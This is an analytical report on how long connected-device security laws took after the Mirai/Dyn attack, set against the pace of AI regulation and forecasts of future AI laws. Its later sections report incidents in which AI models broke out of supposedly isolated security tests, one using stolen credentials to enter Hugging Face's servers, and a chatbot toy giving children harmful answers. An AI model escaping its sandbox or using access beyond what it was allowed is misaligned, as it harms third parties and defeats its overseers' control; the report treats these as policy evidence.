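Most of the manufacturers found the duties straightforward, except the one on updates, which was hard to meet because of long supply chains and small differences from the EU's upcoming rules. None said it did not intend to comply.

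The firms that answered were probably better than average. Some companies refused to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting they had broken the rules, despite reassurances that there would be none. Almost half of the respondents had their headquarters in the UK, compared with about a sixth of the 394 manufacturers on the list. Only two respondents were based in Asia, although 83 of the listed manufacturers were Chinese.

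Because so few firms responded, the contractors also examined the websites and product information of 70 manufacturers. They found at least partial evidence of compliance on passwords for 32, close to the survey's result. They found such evidence on the contact point for 24, about a third, whereas 58% of firms had claimed compliance by telephone. The lower figure is more believable, because strangers are supposed to be able to find a contact point. For 34 manufacturers, the contractors found no information on updates.

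DSIT designed the study as a baseline for later comparison. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026), an industry association notice, reports that an interim review of the law was still collecting views from businesses in August 2026. The culture department, DCMS, has taken over the policy from DSIT and is running the review. IoTSF listed the topics for a round-table with officials: dealings with government and the regulator, the difficulty and cost of complying, effects on businesses and consumers, and how to respond to the EU's Act. Those discussions may show how difficult and expensive compliance has been, but to find out whether devices improved, officials would have to repeat the 2024 check of passwords and update periods, preferably on products they had bought themselves.

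### Has anyone been punished?

OPSS, the British regulator, tests connected products. According to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*, in the year to March 2026 it completed more than 100 assessments of products including smart locks, plugs and thermostats, and checked more than 200 manufacturers' disclosure policies. When it found breaches, it helped the firms correct them. The report does not include how many products failed, which would have been the best available measure of compliance.

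OPSS does not seem to have used its formal powers under the PSTI Act. It can fine a firm or order it to comply, stop sales or recall products, and in *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024) it promises to publish every compliance, stop and recall notice it serves. Its two lists of enforcement actions for April 2025 to March 2026 cover construction products and unsafe goods such as toys, but contain no action under the Act. The list for October 2024 to March 2025 has no heading for connected devices. The lists stop at the end of March 2026, and no later fine under the Act seems to have made the news.

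OPSS chose this restraint. In the same year, it made unannounced inspections of 28 manufacturers of heat-treated safety glass, banned sales in nine cases and issued warnings to 25 of the firms. That priority is understandable, since failing glass can injure people. OPSS describes its work on connected devices as building evidence for future enforcement.

The British duties applied 90 months after the Dyn attack. If the delay is measured to the first formal enforcement action instead, it had reached at least 113 months by the end of March 2026 and was still growing, assuming OPSS took no action in the regime's first five months.

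California's record is harder to assess because SB 327 does not require the public lawyers who enforce it to publish their actions. A settlement between one county and a small importer could easily go unnoticed. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has used the law in almost seven years, whereas the British lists allow at least a partial answer.

Advice may well be enough for large brands, which have reputations to protect and retailers that insist on compliance. It is unlikely to influence sellers who can change their name and open a new listing. DSIT found that 88% of 416 brands sold through at least one online marketplace, such as Amazon or eBay, so this part of the market is large.

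### The botnets of 2025 and early 2026

Large botnets of household devices still existed after the first laws began to apply. In May 2025 an attack of about 6.3 terabits per second hit the website Krebs on Security. It was ten times the size of Mirai's 2016 attack on the same site and came from Aisuru, a botnet made up mostly of home routers, cameras and video recorders. By that autumn Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, had measured an Aisuru attack at 29.7 terabits per second.

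Two other botnets consisted largely of cheap television boxes that run a free version of Google's Android. Google said in a lawsuit in July 2025 that BadBox 2.0 had infected more than ten million devices. Kimwolf, which researchers described in detail in January 2026, had infected more than two million.

| Botnet | Main devices | Main ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Aisuru | Routers, cameras, video recorders | Software flaws, some default passwords, a hacked update server |
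| BadBox 2.0 | Television boxes, tablets, projectors | Malware installed before sale or during set-up |
| Kimwolf | Television boxes | A debugging connection left open without a password |

Attackers still used default passwords to break into devices, but no longer as their main method. In April 2025 Aisuru's operators broke into a server that supplied updates to Totolink routers, so routers could receive the malware when they tried to update. A unique password would not have prevented this, nor would it have protected buyers of BadBox devices, which often came with malware already installed.

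This fits two explanations. Bans on shared passwords may have closed the easiest route, leaving attackers to find others. Or attackers may have added new methods as they became available, as Mirai's operators did in November 2016, when one version began spreading through a flaw in routers. Counts of infected devices rarely include purchase dates, so we cannot tell how many of Aisuru's routers and cameras were older than the rules.

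The television boxes are a different case, because many were still on sale while the botnets grew. Weak enforcement also misses this sort of product. Britain's three duties do not mention malware or open connections. Kimwolf exploited the kind of unused opening that the 2018 code had advised manufacturers to close, but ministers left that guideline out of the law. California's general test of reasonable security would probably cover both faults, but a government lawyer would have to find a manufacturer to sue. The EU's Act will require secure default settings from December 2027.

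Location also matters, because by October 2025 much of Aisuru's traffic came from devices on American home networks, where only state laws and the improvements manufacturers make for other markets protect buyers.

### How long until the devices in use change

A rule about new products reaches homes as people replace their old ones. As a rough estimate, suppose that devices last ten years, as Schneier expected of video recorders, that owners replace them at an even rate, and that 86% of new ones comply, the share in the 2025 check of British shops. After *t* years, the share of devices in use that comply is 0.86 × *t*/10, which reaches half after 5.8 years.

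A growing market shortens the wait because more of the devices in use are new. IoT Analytics expected the number of connected devices worldwide to grow by 14% in 2025. If the number in use grows at that rate every year, the share bought since the rule began is 1 − (1 − *t*/10)/1.14^*t* after *t* years. That share multiplied by 0.86 reaches half after about 3.4 years.

| | UK duties | EU main duties |
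|---|---|---|
| Duties apply | April 2024 | December 2027 |
| Half of devices in use comply, growing market | September 2027 | May 2031 |
| Half of devices in use comply, steady market | February 2030 | October 2033 |
| Months from the Dyn attack to that point | 131 to 160 | 175 to 204 |

By this crude calculation, the extra delay is roughly three and a half to six years after the rules begin to apply. Fitness trackers probably wear out in less than ten years, which would shorten it. The 86% comes from popular products and is probably too high for the market as a whole. The EU figures also depend on manufacturers there complying as readily as those selling in British shops.

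Britain's rules help by covering any product that a shop makes available after the starting date, including stock made earlier, so manufacturers told DSIT that they might have to scrap goods already in the supply chain. The EU's Act exempts units that are already on the market.

Software updates could shorten the wait much more, because they improve devices that people already own, as Deutsche Telekom's automatic patches did in 2016. But California and Britain do not require updates, and the EU will require them only for products that reach the market from December 2027.

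## How long has AI regulation taken so far?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That is the best single date for the start of AI's mass deployment, although software that learns from data had already been ranking job applicants and choosing social media posts for years.

OpenAI had sold access to an earlier language model, GPT-3, since 2020, but mostly to software developers. ChatGPT was open to anyone with a browser, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users about two months after its release. Mass use therefore began almost at release, whereas the date for connected devices could be wrong by two years. *SB 867* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI toys by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also dates the spread of chatbots into daily life from ChatGPT.

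For some rules, it makes more sense to count from an earlier date. The EU's high-risk duties cover uses such as hiring and credit, which companies had automated long before 2022. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published its evidence of racial bias in the COMPAS court software. The first high-risk duties will apply 138 months after that article, about as long as Britain's device law took after its first warning.

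Applying the device standard strictly would give general-purpose models a later starting date. Devices reached mass deployment when consumers had a billion of them. Many households own several, so the equivalent number of people is smaller, perhaps a few hundred million, and ChatGPT had that many weekly users only in 2024 or early 2025. Starting then would shorten every delay by about two years and make the delay negative for several AI laws. The release date is therefore the cautious choice, since it makes legislators look slower.

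The other two starting points are harder to date. For language models, a reasonable first warning is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a March 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. Starting there adds 21 months to each delay. Wedd's index starts with prompt injection in September 2022, which adds less than three months. AI also had no early equivalent of the Dyn attack. The harm that did most to produce a law was the suicide on 28 February 2024 of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had grown attached to a chatbot. His death is relevant to laws about companion chatbots but has little to do with other AI laws.

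### What the first AI laws require

The delays below are measured from ChatGPT's release and rounded to whole months in the same way as for the device laws. The EU's date of enactment is the day the Council adopted the text, as with the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Rule | Enacted | Applied | Months to enactment / application |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | 10 July 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 7 / 9 |
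| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | 21 May 2024 | 2 Feb 2025 | 18 / 26 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 May 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 18 / 32 |
| California, SB 53 (frontier models) | 29 Sept 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 34 / 37 |
| California, SB 243 (companion chatbots) | 13 Oct 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 34 / 37 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 21 Jan 2025 | 22 Jan 2026 | 26 / 38 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 Dec 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 | 37 / 49 |
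| California, SB 867 (AI toys) | 10 Sept 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 45 / 49 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk, listed uses | 21 May 2024 | 2 Dec 2027 | 18 / 60 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk, regulated products | 21 May 2024 | 2 Aug 2028 | 18 / 68 |

If the AI Act is counted once, by its duties for general-purpose models, the seven laws took a median of 34 months to be enacted and 37 to apply, compared with 118 and 148 for devices. The median time to application rises only to 38 months if we either count the AI Act by its first high-risk date or add Britain and the US federal government, which have no such law after 48 months. But three of the seven laws are Californian and New York's is modelled on one of those, so the sample is effectively smaller than seven.

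China was fastest. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) in April 2023. Three months later, it issued the final version with six other agencies. Providers that offer such software to the public must train their models on lawfully obtained data, protect users' information, label generated images and video, and keep out content that the state prohibits. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public. The draft had required providers to guarantee that training data was accurate, but the final version requires only effective steps to improve its accuracy.

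No legislature had to vote on these measures, and the agencies could add the services to an existing register of algorithms. China had also completed its rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-made media, by 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. Japan's quick device rule had a similar advantage.

The first rules of the EU's AI Act took effect in February 2025 and ban practices such as social scoring, AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, help the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But the EU's AI Office could not enforce these duties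 until 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers both industrial policy and safety. According to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), it requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and nuclear safety, and clear labels on products that use generative AI. The South Korean government called it the world's first comprehensive set of AI laws. It was the first to take full effect, but the EU enacted its Act eight months before South Korea did. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, so the first fine should come no earlier than January 2027, about 50 months after ChatGPT's release.

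California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which it defines by the computation used to train them. Their developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, about three months before it took effect.

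New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then rewrote it to mostly match California's law, as Oregon had done with California's SB 327, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, dates the final signature to 27 March 2026. Developers will have to publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents from January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

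California's governor signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). These are AI systems that answer like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable user might think the chatbot is human, the operator must make clear that it is not. Operators must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a breach can sue for $1,000 per violation, or for actual damages if these are higher.

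SB 243 took effect 22 months after Setzer's death, a shorter lag than that of any device rule counted from Dyn. Unlike the device rules, which all followed Dyn, SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no lag to measure, because the governors signed them before any AI system had caused the kind of catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the governor signed it within nine months. But Wiener had introduced a stricter frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, the process took 20 months, about as long as it did for SB 327.

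Older laws reached chatbots sooner than any of these. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked access in Italy and restored it in late April, after making changes that satisfied the authority. As with Germany's 2017 ban on the Cayla doll, the regulator used a general power and had to find a breach that fitted it. Italy could act over privacy and children's access, but data protection law barely covers the risk that a model might help somebody attack a power station.

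### The EU started early and then postponed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. None of the device laws started before the devices were in mass use, and among the older American examples only aviation regulation did. Even so, the AI Act's first duties for high-risk systems are due 79 months after the proposal, compared with 63 months for the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act.

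The original plan's main duties cover high-risk AI. Companies that sell AI for listed sensitive uses, or as a safety component of certain regulated products, must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow human oversight and have the system assessed before sale. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the date for listed uses to 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the date for products to 2 August 2028, 12 months later. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, just over seven months after the proposal, whereas the AI Act itself took 37 months to enact. The new law came into force on 27 July, six days before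 the first of the old deadlines.

The recitals give two reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, so companies had no agreed way to show that they complied, and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The law firm Cooley describes the missing standards as the main reason for moving the first date. The EU had postponed its wireless rules in 2023 for much the same reason, and the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are late too. In all three cases legislators wrote broad requirements, left the detail to standards bodies and set a date before anyone knew how long the standards would take. This part of the delay was unrelated to whether politicians noticed the problem in time.

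The postponement may last longer than 16 months in practice, because the AI Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the deadline, unless their design changed significantly. According to the new regulation's recitals, the exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company sells one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same program afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such exemption, so each camera has to meet the rules on the day it reaches the market. Software changes more often than cameras do, so many exempt programs will lose their exemption at the next major redesign, though a company might put off that redesign to avoid an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

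The first new date falls nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. Some products will be covered by both laws. A maker of cameras that recognise faces in a crowd, for example, would need to meet the AI Act's rules on biometric systems and the device rules on updates, default settings and flaws. To avoid one overlap, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, as far as the manufacturer's EU declaration covers it. The AI Act's other duties, such as those on training data and human oversight, still apply separately. Manufacturers may also need assessment bodies for both laws at the same time, and the regulation already lets some existing bodies check AI in products for 18 months while they seek formal approval.

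Some deadlines did not move. Since 2 August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Generative systems already on sale had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. From 2 December the regulation also banned AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A company that does not intend its system for this can still break the law if users can easily and repeatedly produce such images and the safeguards are inadequate.

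### Two California laws on talking toys

Talking toys prompted bills in California in both periods, which allows a close comparison. SB 327, the device security law, grew partly out of the scandal over Cayla. SB 867 forbids companies to make or sell toys that contain companion chatbots. It adds one operative sentence to the chapter that SB 243 created, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026).

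| | SB 327 (devices) | SB 867 (AI toys) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 13 February 2017 | 5 January 2026 |
| Signed | 28 September 2018 | 10 September 2026 |
| Months from introduction to signature | 19 | 8 |
| Months from signature to application | 15 | 4 |
| Final Assembly vote | 53–22 | 74–1 |
| What it covers | Most internet-connected devices | Toys for under-16s with a companion chatbot |
| What it requires | Reasonable security | No manufacture or sale until 2031 |
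| Who can enforce it | Public lawyers | Anyone injured by a breach |

The toys of 2025 were more alarming than those of 2015. According to the committee's analysis, Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, sent a child's speech over the internet and chose its replies from thousands of lines people had written. Mattel later withdrew it over privacy concerns. The new toys use language models, which generate their replies. In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, published tests of four AI toys. Kumma, a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail. Three of the four toys relied on some version of ChatGPT's technology, although OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models.

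The researchers tested only four toys and, unlike typical users, were trying to provoke bad answers. But the finding was easy to explain to legislators because it came from the toy's own words, whereas explaining Cayla's flaw required an argument about Bluetooth and what a stranger might do.

State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both SB 243 and SB 867, also linked the toys to Setzer's suicide. In his statement in the committee's analysis, he argues that the same technology is now inside toys. None of the incidents behind SB 327 had killed anyone.

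The two bills also differed in how much they had to define. Jackson's bill set a standard for a huge range of products, so legislators had to decide what reasonable security meant, which devices the bill covered and what a good password was. Padilla's bill only had to define a toy and forbid a sale, because SB 243 had already defined a companion chatbot and given injured people a right to sue. A temporary ban is also easier to vote for than a permanent one. In *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, Senator Steve Padilla's office described the bill as a "pause button" that would give legislators time to write proper protections.

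The comparison is less favorable to 2026 than it first appears, because SB 327 specified how manufacturers could make a device acceptable, while SB 867 postpones that question for toys. Its ban expires on 1 January 2031, and its text does not require anyone to write safety standards before then. If the endpoint is a rule that allows safe AI toys to be sold, California has not reached it.

Opposition to SB 867 in 2026 was much weaker than opposition to SB 327, which manufacturers, the Chamber of Commerce and the security industry had all fought. Only the Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against what it sees as excessive litigation, opposed SB 867 outright, arguing that its definition of a toy was too broad and would invite lawsuits. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy. Legislators lowered the age limit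 from 18 to 16 but left out the word "knowingly". Few established companies had much to lose because AI toys were a small, new market. In Collingridge's terms, this was probably the best time to act.

The legislative calendar also explains some of the gap. Jackson introduced SB 327 in the first year of a two-year session, so it could sit in the inactive file for seven months and come back. Padilla introduced SB 867 in the second year, when a bill that misses the end of August lapses. LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) shows that both houses gave final approval on 31 August. The bill could hardly have taken much longer than eight months and still become law.

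SB 898, the bill on software updates, shows how much a bill's subject mattered. Weber Pierson introduced it in the same month as the toy ban, and both reached the same Assembly committee on 13 August 2026. The committee sent the toy ban on by 11 votes to none and held the update bill. Legislators had had eight years to think about connected devices and only months for AI toys, so familiarity with a problem did little to speed up legislation. The update bill would have placed a continuing cost on many established manufacturers, while the toy ban placed none on most of them.

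Counting the time until each law applies gives a similar result. Consumer groups published Cayla's flaws on 6 December 2016, and SB 327 applied 37 months later. The toy ban will apply about 14 months after the November 2025 tests. But it starts a week after Christmas, so shops can sell AI toys for one more holiday season. Families can also keep the ones they have.

### What is still missing

The United States has no general federal law on AI. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

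Two drafts from 2026 suggest what a general law might contain. A bipartisan House proposal in June would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A September draft from Senate negotiators goes further and would place a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Senate draft would also override state laws. Either could therefore shorten the federal delay while removing duties that already apply in California. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

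Unlike device makers, AI developers face several different state laws, so they have a reason to want one federal rule. Those laws also give each side something to trade, and bargaining over them could take as long as writing the safety duties.

Britain has no AI act either. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, the government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models. More than two years later, ministers had not introduced a bill. In October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

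There is also no binding worldwide rule on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it leaves them much choice in how they apply its principles to private companies.

### Are the incidents of 2026 triggers?

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, an American AI developer, disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases involving their own models, according to reports by CNN in August and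 the Indian Express in September.

These incidents came too late to have started any of the laws in the table. The Senate's September draft included a power to block unsafe models, which reports of the House's June draft did not mention. This fits the idea that the break-ins hardened opinion, but it is weak evidence, because the drafts came from different chambers and negotiators may have discussed such a power long before. The incidents are also poor focusing events in Birkland's sense, because the public learned of them from the companies' own announcements and no group of victims came forward to demand a law.

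Deaths linked to chatbots have had a clearer effect, at least in California. Setzer's family sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, nearly eight months after his death, and the case was widely reported. Padilla and a colleague introduced SB 243 three months later. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that his death, and leaked Meta documents about chatbots having "romantic" conversations with children, brought the bill more attention. Raine died after the bill was introduced, but his death probably made it harder to oppose.

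Lawsuits helped here by naming a victim, a company and a product, and by making private conversations public. They could not help after the Dyn attack, because the cameras' owners had no loss to sue over. Legal pressure is still growing. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These suits may lead to settlements that change chatbots before Congress acts, and companies could then argue that a statute is unnecessary.

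The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images was quicker still. The recitals mention only the spread of systems that make such images since 2024, but the most likely trigger is the scandal at the turn of 2026 over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which users had prompted to undress women and children in photographs. The ban began to apply about eleven months later. Legislators could move that fast because they added it to the Digital Omnibus, a bill that was already under negotiation and had to pass before August. In Kingdon's terms, the politics and the legal text were in place when the problem arose.

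In Britain, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, in late November 2026. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was close to a "tipping point". In his view, the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Two days later the AI minister advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

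Unlike the break-ins during tests, the attack was sudden, it involved a service that millions of people rely on, and ministers and the public learned of it together. But Burnham's main argument was about the prospect of AI that improves itself without human direction. He was drawing on a letter of 29 November from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's statement that there are "no known methods" for making a model behave consistently as its developers intend. The letter and the attack arrived within days of each other, so it is hard to separate their effects, and the expert warning may have mattered as much as the incident.

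Neither has yet led to an AI bill. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be open about risks and to accept independent testing. He also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027. It would commit governments to human control of AI, beneficial use, disclosure of risks and outside checks on developers. Such a compact would normally be a political promise with no legal force. The summit is planned for November 2027, five years after ChatGPT's release, though Barker thinks Burnham's timetable could still change sharply.

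In the announcement, the government promised to pass only one piece of legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had introduced a year earlier. The bill would bring data centres and managed IT providers under security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It puts no duties on companies for developing AI models, and it doesn't cover government services such as the DWP's. Ministers have promised an amendment committing them to review whether it should cover them.

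## What does the device record predict for AI rules, and how far can it be trusted?

The simplest way to forecast AI rules is to add the delay of each of three device laws to a starting date for AI. California's law applied 38 months after the Dyn attack, Britain's applied after 90 months, and the EU's main duties are due to apply after 134.

| Starting date for AI | Plus California's 38 months | Plus Britain's 90 | Plus the EU's 134 |
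|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022 | January 2026 | May 2030 | January 2034 |
| OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in, 21 July 2026 | September 2029 | January 2034 | September 2037 |

The January 2026 entry matches the month when two Californian laws and South Korea's AI Basic Act began to apply, but mostly by luck. The device delays in the table run from the first large harm, whereas ChatGPT's release marks the start of mass use. Counted from mass deployment, the device delays are 96, 148 and 191 months, which added to ChatGPT's release give November 2030, March 2035 and October 2038.

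Those dates are already wrong as forecasts of a first rule. China's measures on generative AI applied nine months after ChatGPT's release, and the EU's first bans applied 26 months after it. Seven AI laws will apply by 1 January 2027, 49 months after the release. Connected devices were 49 months past the start of mass deployment in early 2016, when none of the device rules applied. The same is true if mass deployment started in 2014, the latest plausible year. So the device record does not support expecting a decade to pass before the first binding AI rule.

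### A harm closer in kind to Mirai

Counting from July 2026 at least compares one harm with another. That month, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*). According to *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to be isolated. An agent found a way onto the internet, and the models used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, apparently to get information they needed for the task.

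As with Mirai, the victim was a company that had no part in running the product that attacked it. The harm came 44 months after mass use began for AI and 58 months after for devices. In both cases, specialists had warned of something like it for years.

Millions of people noticed the Dyn attack because they could not reach their usual websites, but the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the company responsible. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI has long described its models as dangerous and that investors take this to mean the models are powerful. The break-in may therefore resemble the attack on OVH in September 2016, which specialists noticed a month before the public had any reason to care. If so, AI's first large harm is still to come, and every date in the table's second row is too early.

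The September 2037 date in that row is roughly what to expect from a government that began with nothing in July 2026 and then worked as slowly as the EU did on devices. It is not a forecast for the EU, which already has an AI Act. It is more relevant to the US Congress and Britain, neither of which has a general AI law.

### How little three cases support

Suppose that the next delay is exchangeable with the three earlier ones. This means that nobody has any advance reason to expect one of the four to be longer or shorter than the others, so each possible ranking is equally likely. The new delay then has a one-in-four chance of being the shortest, a one-in-four chance of being the longest, and a two-in-four chance of falling between the shortest and longest of the other three. For *n* earlier cases, the chance of falling within their range is

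(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

With three cases, the probability that the next one falls within their range is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or one half. Even under a generous assumption, then, a forecast of "between 38 and 134 months" is as likely to be wrong as right, and the formula doesn't show how far outside the range a miss would fall. A forecast with 90% confidence would require 19 comparable cases.

Counting more laws can raise the percentage without adding evidence. All seven device rules also fall between 38 and 134 months, and with seven cases the formula gives 75% for the same range. Adding Oregon's law makes it 78%, but the extra confidence is false because that law nearly copies California's, and a forecaster would learn nothing about legislators from it.

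The assumption of exchangeability might be reasonable for predicting how long a fourth government would take to pass a device law, because that government would face the same products and the same botnet. An AI law does not share those causes. The differences between California, Britain and the EU show how much governments vary in dealing with one technology, and differences between technologies are probably larger.

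We can roughly check the formula against older American laws. The three device laws were enacted between 23 and 96 months after the Dyn attack. Congress took 36 years to regulate car design after the first large harm, and less than a year to pass each of its two medicines laws. All three older laws fall outside the device range, whereas the formula predicted that one or two would.

The real range also extends higher, because the sample leaves out governments that never acted and the EU's 134 months could still grow.

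### How AI differs from devices

A better forecast has to adjust for how AI differs from connected devices. The table gives a judgement of how each difference changes the delay at three stages of regulation.

| Difference | First narrow rule | Comprehensive rule | Effective enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few leading developers | Shorter | Little effect | Shorter for the largest models |
| Central updates | Little effect | Little effect | Shorter |
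| Legislators' attention | Shorter | Shorter | Little effect |
| Rivalry between states | Mixed | Longer | Longer |
| Industry spending | Slightly longer | Longer | Longer |
| Dependence on technical standards | Little effect | Longer | Longer |

A small group of companies builds the most capable AI models, whereas Copper Horse counted 491 makers of popular connected devices in 2025. A legislature can quickly write duties for so few companies, and a regulator can easily find them. This advantage disappears when a law covers uses of AI. Any software company can sell a program that ranks job applicants, so that market looks more like the one for cheap cameras, with many sellers. Hadfield and Clark (2026) note in *Regulatory Markets* that so many people can now build on general models that the designers cannot test every use.

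Most people use a model that runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it for everyone at once. OpenAI altered ChatGPT within weeks to satisfy Italy's data protection authority. Hosted AI should comply with new rules much faster than connected devices, which will need roughly three and a half to six years after a rule begins before half of those in use comply. Quick repairs could also remove legislators' reason to act, although this effect is probably small. The exception is models that people can download and run themselves, because nobody can recall the copies after a developer publishes them, much as nobody can fix a video recorder that can't be patched.

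**Legislators' attention.** AI oversight had many advocates before ChatGPT existed, while device security had few before 2016. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found 84 published sets of ethical principles for AI by 2019, and a 2018 American survey in which 84% agreed that AI needs careful management.

The same paper makes the best-known claim about the speed of AI regulation, that the debate moved from principles to EU proposals about twice as fast as it had for data protection. The data protection period runs from the principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, issued in 1980 to the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. For AI, the OECD published its principles in 2019 and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Fifteen years compared with two would make AI more than seven times as fast, and Percy and colleagues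 do not show how they arrived at a factor of two.

The comparison also uses different end points, since the 1995 date is for an adopted law and the 2021 date is for a proposal. It is fairer to count to when each law's rules apply. The Directive applied from 1998, 18 years after the OECD's principles. The AI Act's first high-risk duties are due in December 2027, about eight and a half years after the AI principles. So "twice as fast" is about right, though perhaps by accident. Percy and colleagues saw the speed as a warning that the rules might be ineffective. Three of the four worked for Playtech, a gambling software company that uses AI, so they had some interest in caution, but their warning has some support because negotiators did have to repair the AI Act midway.

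Attention leads to bills more reliably than to laws. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that more members of Congress were willing to regulate AI but that regulation might not come quickly. On the same day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November midterm elections as essentially gone.

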